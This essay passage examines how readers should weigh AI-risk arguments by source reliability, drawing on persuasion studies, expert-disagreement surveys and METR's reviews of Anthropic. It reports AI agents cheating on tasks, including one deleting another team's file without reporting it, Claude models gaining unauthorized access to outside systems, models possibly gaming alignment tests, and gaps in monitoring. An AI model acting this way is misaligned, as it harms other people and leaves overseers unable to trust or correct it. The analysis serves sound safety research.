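People also judge speakers by whether their claims are plausible. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, asked 131 people to rate the reliability of various speakers, such as a nurse, from 0 to 10, then to rate them again after hearing each make a claim. A plausible claim, such as that drinking plenty of fluids is good for a severe cough, raised the average rating by about 0.5. An implausible one, such as that Valium is good for a severe cough, lowered it by about 1.1. When the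 researchers repeated this with 79 people, plausible claims again raised the ratings, but the result for implausible claims was inconclusive.

In a larger experiment, 416 people were told nothing about reliability. Some read that the nurse had recommended Valium for a cough and later said that a new medicine could prevent heart attacks. Others read the second claim after a plausible first one. Across several such stories, people found the second claim about 0.6 points out of 10 less convincing when the first was implausible.

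This could easily happen to Christiano. A listener who finds a machine takeover far-fetched will trust him less for predicting one, and may then doubt his reports of how AI systems behave. Some of this is reasonable, because people who say implausible things are probably wrong more often. But the listener's lower trust comes entirely from her first impression of the claim, so it isn't a separate reason to reject the claim. Collins and colleagues point out that the same process could drive political groups apart, as each side distrusts the other for saying unexpected things.

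Some participants took an unreliable speaker's claim as evidence that the opposite was true. Among 99 people who rated claims instead of speakers, an unreliable source, such as a drug addict recommending a cough remedy, lowered belief in the claim by about 0.7 points. In a repeat with 79 people, belief fell by about 1.7 points. Reliable sources raised belief by about two points in both experiments.

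Someone's claim is a reason to believe the opposite only if they are more likely to make it when it is false than when it is true. A long list of failed warnings doesn't show this about people who predict catastrophe. Even if burnt toast causes ninety-nine out of a hundred of a smoke detector's alarms, the detector is still more likely to go off when there is a fire than when there isn't. Someone who becomes *less* worried about AI because a doomsayer warned about it is probably making a mistake, even if she is right to ignore him.

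### Looking it up

Someone who doubts both the speaker and her own judgment can try to check the claim. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) tested whether searching online helps people recognize false news in *Online Searches to Evaluate Misinformation Can Increase its Perceived Veracity*. According to Scimex's *Fact checking fake news may make you believe it*, they asked 3,006 people to rate the accuracy of recent news stories and encouraged some of them to search online first. The people encouraged to search were 19% more likely to rate a false story as true. For example, if 30% of people would believe a story without searching, about 36% would believe it after searching. Four repeats of the experiment gave consistent results.

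Searching increased belief in false stories mainly among people whose search engines returned low-quality information. It also increased belief in true stories from low-quality sources, but the evidence was inconsistent for true stories from mainstream sources. So searching made people more likely to believe stories from low-quality sources, whether or not the stories were true. If belief in true and false stories rises by the same proportion, the likelihood ratio of a reader's verdict doesn't change, so she becomes more confident but no more accurate.

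A reader who looks up a technical term from Christiano's argument may have a similar problem, though long arguments about the future are very different from news stories, as are the months Nielsen spent on AI risk from a quick search. If the term is used mostly by people who worry about AI, they will have written most of the pages she finds. She would do better to look for the best criticism of the argument, which may use different words.

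### Facts, true and false

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 AI models, including some of the most advanced of May 2025. In most of the conversations, the model tried to persuade the person of a position on one of 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers then used an AI model with web search to check 466,769 of the chatbots' factual claims, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers.

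The researchers instructed the models to use one of several methods of persuasion, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. Offering a lot of facts and evidence was the most effective method, moving people by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 when the models were told only to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the message to the individual added less than one point.

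About 81% of the claims were accurate, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. For example, one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when the researchers told it to rely on information, compared with 78% under other instructions. With the most persuasive combination of methods, the models moved people by an estimated 15.9 points and made about 22 factual claims per conversation, 29.7% of which were inaccurate.

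The false claims don't seem to have made the models persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made slightly more false claims but didn't become more convincing. They think the inaccuracy was more likely a by-product of packing in so many factual claims. Even so, people who were good at noticing false claims should have resisted the least accurate models, but those were often the most persuasive. The researchers didn't ask people which claims they believed, so the study can't show how many of the false ones they noticed. It also doesn't show that people ended up with worse opinions, since most of the issues were policy questions with no agreed answer.

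Being open to facts can also bring people closer to the truth. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested an AI model that tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Among people who had leaned toward believing a theory, 16.5% ended up leaning against it after talking to the ordinary version, compared with only 5.7% when the model was told not to use evidence or reasoned counterarguments. Telling the model to be brief halved the length of its messages and cut the number of claims by about a third, but didn't detectably weaken the effect. A few relevant facts may therefore be as persuasive as many, at least when they address a particular false belief that someone holds.

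In two studies, knowing who was speaking mattered less than one might expect. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* found that the dialogues worked even when people thought they were talking to a human. In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them didn't detectably weaken its effect. By contrast, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a general warning helped protect people when they saw it before a model tried to change their minds. Such a warning is a form of class-based discounting. It can protect people from a misleading model, but it may also make them resist an accurate one, because it doesn't distinguish true claims from false ones.

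Together, these experiments suggest that people respond to evidence but often can't tell whether it is accurate, so whether they end up nearer the truth depends largely on who chose the evidence. A reader who finds Christiano's argument full of relevant facts has learned something about it, but much less than if she had checked the facts.

### Hearing the case for AI risk

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field tested whether short readings about AI risk would change the minds of people who work on AI. He randomly assigned each of 111 researchers, engineers and graduate students one of four texts. Three were warnings, one each by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Before and after reading, participants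 rated their agreement with nine statements, including one that people can always turn off AI systems that behave badly.

Those who read the warnings became slightly more worried, but the change was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence that the arguments have no effect, because only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text if they were evenly divided, and the reading took less than five minutes. About a tenth of the people Field wrote to took part, so the sample may also have been unusual.

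Field also found that many of these experts knew little about the arguments. 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all benefit from gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. Those who knew such ideas tended to worry more. Among people familiar with scalable oversight, or ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought we could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others. Field suspects that skepticism often comes from not knowing the research. But worry could also lead people to learn about these ideas, because those who already worry about AI have more reason to learn the vocabulary.

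A live audience responded more strongly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of people at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put questions and counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions at the end. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them answered the survey both before and after.

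They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that companies could develop it largely without outside interference. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, which is about the change that evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.3 would produce in one person. How people responded depended on how much they said they already knew about the subject:

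| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers may have changed their estimates the most because they had the most to learn, while people who knew the argument had already taken it into account. Or they may have been the least able to spot its weak points. Both explanations predict this result, so the survey can't distinguish between them. The two self-described experts who lowered their estimates are too few to show that knowledge makes people skeptical. Newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers, but this doesn't show that the argument is sound, because people gain confidence from bad arguments too.

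The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and its initial estimates were far above the median of 5% in a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Kestin and Soares had no comparison group, such as an audience that heard an equally skillful speaker defend the opposite view, so nobody can tell how much of the change was due to the quality of the argument. Soares was also studying the effect of his own talk.

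### Eight weeks of debate

A talk or a few pages may not be enough to judge the argument. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues gave the skeptics and concerned experts in their adversarial collaboration eight weeks in spring 2023 to read background material, make forecasts, and debate online and in video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

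| Group | Median risk of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Measured as odds, the skeptics' median estimate rose by about a fifth and the concerned group's fell by a quarter. Even these shifts overstate how much the two groups persuaded each other, because three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to politicians and the public starting to pay more attention to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4.

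Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for why people changed their minds so little, the first being that participants hadn't understood each other or tried hard enough. Scott Alexander had suggested something like this about the earlier forecasting tournament, where many people saw the arguments for the first time while working on a dozen other questions. This explanation fits the new study badly, because participants spent many hours on it and could summarize the other side's arguments well.

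Two groups who could each explain the other's case still gave very different estimates, so at least one of them was probably judging the arguments badly. This counts against the view that understanding an argument is enough to judge it. But the study chose people because they disagreed strongly, so it doesn't show how often careful readers in general would end up so far apart.

The second explanation, that the groups expected different things to happen in the next few years, accounted for little of the gap. One of the best questions for narrowing the gap was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Such a finding would make the skeptics more worried, since they distrusted theoretical arguments. The concerned group would be less worried if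 years of progress went by without one. But most of the questions that mattered to one group mattered much less to the other. The concerned participants most wanted to know how research on controlling AI would go, while the skeptics were more interested in whether AI would help create lethal technologies or try to gain power in harmful ways.

The third explanation, that the groups had different expectations about the more distant future, explained the disagreement better. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the skeptics and 88% among the concerned. But the concerned group's median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could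 lead to extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Agreeing that AI will become very capable therefore settles only part of Christiano's argument, because the premises about aims, correction and timing are harder to agree on.

The last explanation was that the groups had different views of how the world works. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, so a rapid extinction would be very surprising. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to others, as it was for large mammals on most continents when humans arrived. These are base rates from different reference classes, so even after dozens of hours with the arguments, the participants were still relying on the kind of evidence that reading an argument is supposed to make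 unnecessary. They may have been right to, since the arguments alone didn't establish how likely a catastrophe was.

For both groups, one of the most informative questions about the future was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that participants would take such a change as a sign of surprising new evidence. That inference is sensible if the peers examine the evidence separately. But if each waits for the others to change their minds first, the group can keep its estimate long after its members have seen reasons to doubt it.

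## What a reader of AI risk arguments must still take on trust

Even a reader who never mistook a bad argument for a good one would have to take much of the case for AI risk on trust, because she can't see most of the evidence herself. She relies on the writer to report the facts accurately, to leave out nothing important, and to judge how strongly each step supports the next.

In *Argument Screens Off Authority*, Ernie's credentials stop mattering only "if we really believe Ernie" that his argument includes every step he took and all the support he considered. So even in Yudkowsky's example, the hearer takes the speaker's word that the argument is complete. Hahn and colleagues' calculation applies to each claim that a hearer takes on trust. If the source is doubtful, even decisive evidence can raise the hearer's confidence only by a limited amount.

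Writers also pass on other people's testimony. Häggström (2026), in *Crunch time is now more than ever*, wants to pull the emergency brakes on AI almost immediately. He relies on a report by METR, on Anthropic's own estimate of how much of its research AI does, and on the judgment of Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR. Cotra had not worked on the report and had read only its public version, so a reader who treats her judgment and the report as independent evidence counts some of the same evidence twice.

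Details can change when one source cites another. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of a recent speed-up at Anthropic, and called this guess very uncertain. Linch's *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (2026) attributes "almost all" of it to AI. The exaggeration is small, but a reader who doesn't open METR's report can't notice it.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) distinguishes trusting evaluators' honesty from trusting their judgment. Outside scientists generally have to trust that a group like METR isn't lying, but ideally they could read its evidence and form their own views on the hard scientific questions. The record of past doomsayers is mainly evidence about judgment, since most of them seem to have believed what they said. It gives a reader little reason to doubt a measurement Christiano reports, and more reason to doubt his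 reasoning from that measurement to a catastrophe.

### Capability

Anyone can try the AI models that companies have released, and a specialist can run her own tests on them, but neither can directly check whether AI is speeding up AI research inside the companies. That question matters most to Christiano's version of this premise.

The best public evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent over eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A rate of 1.3 or 3 times the old one would not have surprised them.

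Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. The main evidence left in the public version is a score that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the results of several ways of analyzing it:

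| Analysis | Recent progress compared with the earlier rate |
| --- | --- |
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

Even a specialist who can argue about which analysis is best can't examine METR's estimates of algorithmic progress or its details about bottlenecks, because Anthropic redacted them. METR also had to trust Anthropic, because it worked from records and interviews and never tried the unreleased models.

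Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR to be implying that it has a stronger case than it can publish. That may be true, but readers can't tell how much stronger. They were in a better position with METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), because METR could say there that the four companies it covered had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

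A reader also has to decide how much to infer from a doubling. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) estimates how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working:

1. AI progress depends on both computing power and better algorithms. If only the algorithms are improving faster than before, they must be improving more than twice as fast, perhaps two to three times.
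2. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important, the work must have sped up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
3. Easy ideas run out, so keeping up the new pace takes still more work. The speed-up might now be about ten times.

Anyone can check that two squared is four and three squared is nine, but it is harder to tell whether squaring is right. If researchers' work counted for two thirds of the result and experiments for one third, the second step would give a factor of only about three to five, instead of four to nine. Cotra calls her result very uncertain but notes that it is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff report. That figure comes from informal polls on Slack, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

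Even experts who work together disagree about such steps. Kwa, another METR researcher, inferred a speed-up from a figure Anthropic had published, and warned that some of his colleagues disagreed with his assumptions. A reader without their training has to trust somebody's judgment here, even if she can follow the algebra.

### Aims

More of the evidence about unintended behavior is public. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* shows how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the test uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one case, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

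| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

These figures support the claim that training can produce behavior nobody intended. The large differences, even between models from one company, also suggest that developers can do a lot to reduce such behavior. A reader doesn't have to trust Christiano on either point.

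She does need to trust Gray Swan's testing. The company keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in training data, which means other specialists can write similar tests but can't repeat this one exactly. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK AI Security Institute reports cheating in all of its own capability evaluations. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that its figures on cheating include only the cases its detection tool caught, and that it may have missed others. A low rate in any such test could therefore mean that a model rarely cheats or that it cheats in ways the testers don't notice.

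Only insiders can search everything a company's models do for bad behavior. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes one such search. Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems in four incidents during security tests. A search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four, so Anthropic widened it to roughly 481 million. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the company found no further incidents as serious. Outsiders have to trust this review, in which one AI model judged what similar models did.

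Inferring dangerous aims from such behavior is another judgment. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that cheating when little is at stake is a sign of worse behavior when the stakes are higher. This is plausible, but cheating to finish a task, like the deception on GitHub, is not strong evidence of lasting aims. Good results are also hard to interpret because, as Cotra points out, training may have made a model safer or only taught it to do well on the companies' alignment tests.

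### Correction and timing

A lay reader checking the premise that AI systems could escape correction can start with what companies publish about their safeguards. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* argues that severe hidden misalignment (roughly, unintended aims) throughout a model's behavior is very unlikely, and that monitoring would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment. The company also lists weaknesses in its case, such as that models may recognize tests more often than it believes. A specialist can look for gaps in this reasoning but can't see all the evidence about how well the monitoring works.

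Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of its risk report when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. Examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a reader who weighed the public evidence perfectly would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much.

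The timing premise depends partly on public promises, which anyone can compare with what companies later announce. By September 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing some training to improve safety. Specialists can also judge the safety methods that companies publish, although Cotra finds that companies usually leave out details that would make the methods more useful to other developers.

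It is harder to find out how much effort goes into safety. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion. Even Anthropic's staff can't know for certain whether a rival would keep going if Anthropic stopped.

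### From the evidence to a takeover

Even a reader with complete access to every company's data couldn't tell whether an AI takeover would succeed. Cotra acknowledges that there is no settled way to measure whether more powerful systems would try to seize control. She also thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead, because AI systems that improve their successors might suddenly become much more capable.

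Christiano has to extrapolate here from systems people can study to systems that don't yet exist. This step depends more on his judgment than on his honesty, and past warnings are more relevant to it than to the rest of his case. Hans Morgenthau also knew facts about the nuclear arms race but drew too confident a conclusion about where it would lead.

### When a speaker's class still counts

We can work out when a hearer who has read an argument should still discount it because of the speaker's class. Let H mean that the warning is right, R everything the hearer learned by reading, C the speaker's class and D that the argument has a certain defect, such as missing counterevidence. If the class matters only because it makes this defect more or less likely, then:

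P(H | R and C) = P(H | R and D) × P(D | R and C) + P(H | R and not D) × P(not D | R and C)

On the right-hand side, the class affects only the probability of the defect. If the defect is no more common in this class than elsewhere, the class makes no difference. It also makes no difference if reading has already shown whether the defect is there, because its probability is then 0 or 1 for every class. And the hearer should apply the formula only once. A discount based on the speaker's class is therefore legitimate under three conditions:

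- The class predicts a specific defect, such as omitted counterevidence or overstated confidence.
- Reading has left that defect unchecked.
- The discount isn't already part of the hearer's starting probability.

A reader can easily break the last condition without noticing. Suppose she would put the risk of some disaster at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, if she ignored the record of failed warnings. She thinks the record should divide those odds by five, which gives 1 to 20, or about 5%. She then reads an argument with a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises the probability to about 17%. If she now remembers that most warnings fail and divides the odds by five again, she ends at about 4%. Because she counted the record twice, she is less worried after reading a good argument for the danger than she was before.

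All three conditions are met in this hypothetical case. A campaign group publishes an essay predicting fully automated AI research within a year, based mainly on evidence that progress at Anthropic has doubled. Someone has checked the group's earlier essays and found that half left out important contrary evidence, compared with a tenth of essays by other writers. A reader follows the new essay easily but hasn't looked at METR's report. Her starting probability came from forecasters and didn't account for the group's habits.

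Suppose the reader would give the prediction a 30% chance if the essay leaves out nothing important and a 10% chance if it leaves something important out. She can't tell which from the essay itself. If an ordinary writer had written it, there would be a 90% chance that nothing important was missing, so she should give the prediction 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 10%, or 28%. Because it came from this group, that chance is only 50%, so she should give the prediction 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 10%, or 20%. She is right to believe the essay less because of who wrote it, even though she understood every step.

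If she then reads METR's report and finds that the group left out the lower estimates of 1.4 and 1.1, her probability should fall to 10%. It should fall just as far if a writer with an excellent record had left them out. If she finds nothing missing, it should rise to 30%, despite the group's bad habits.

The record of failed doom predictions gives a critic no further reason to dismiss the evidence that AI agents cheat, because none of the three conditions holds. Past prophets' mistakes about scripture or world politics give no reason to expect false reports about cheating agents. The critic has seen the results from Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, so she isn't relying on Christiano for them. She has also already accounted for the record by starting from a very low probability of disaster.

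A reader can only partly check other parts of Christiano's argument. Garfinkel's list of Yudkowsky's early forecasts suggests that Yudkowsky, a prominent voice warning about AI, has tended to be overconfident about sudden change. A reader can't fully check whether a takeover forecast has the same flaw, so if she hasn't already allowed for it, she can reasonably assume a somewhat lower probability than the forecast gives. One person's record isn't enough to justify heavily discounting everyone who warns about AI.

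There is less reason to discount what they say about capabilities. In January 2026 Cotra's median forecast was that by the end of the year the best AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. She reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that by early March METR's estimate for a new model was already about 12 hours, and her forecast looked much too conservative. METR's estimate was very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5 to 66 hours, but her mistake resembles the experts' low forecasts in the tournament. Someone who discounts all of Christiano's claims equally would be correcting for exaggeration on capabilities, where people like him have more often been too cautious.

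### Reassurance from companies and investors

The same conditions apply to people who say that AI is safe. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 concluded that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR (2026) found the evidence inadequate. The company relied partly on a staff survey with too few participants and insufficiently detailed answer choices, and its summary counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) adds that the report depended substantially on evidence the public couldn't see. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence that the model couldn't do such work. With only Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have disagreed.

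In the public version of its next report, in August, Anthropic said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also found a figure above two plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

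These cases suggest that a company's public report can sound more certain than its evidence allows. Readers often can't check for this, because the company decides what to redact. A reader who hasn't already allowed for this has some reason to discount the next reassuring report. The discount should be modest, because two reports from one company are far weaker evidence than the count of drug studies that Goldman cites. It should only move her back toward what she believed before reading the report. METR's reviews give her no reason to conclude the opposite of what Anthropic said, since METR agreed both times that the risk was low.

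Companies can also gain from talk of AI's power, so readers can't always tell from their interests which way their claims lean. In the filing for its share sale, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. That statement is hard to explain if the company always plays down its progress.

AI investors such as Sarah Guo also have a stake in the debate, which is a good reason to check her remark that people once thought trains and electricity would end the world. But once someone has looked up the history, Guo's job gives them no further reason to doubt the remark.

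Evaluators also have ties that could affect their judgment. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, which can also revoke any authority METR has there. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. In its report on acceleration, it adds that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that METR could lose future access if it criticizes redactions.

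If these ties made METR too lenient, the true acceleration might be higher than it estimated, and a reader should be more worried. A reader who thinks METR's staff worry too much about AI would lower the estimate instead. The redacted evidence might show which reader is right, but neither can see it.
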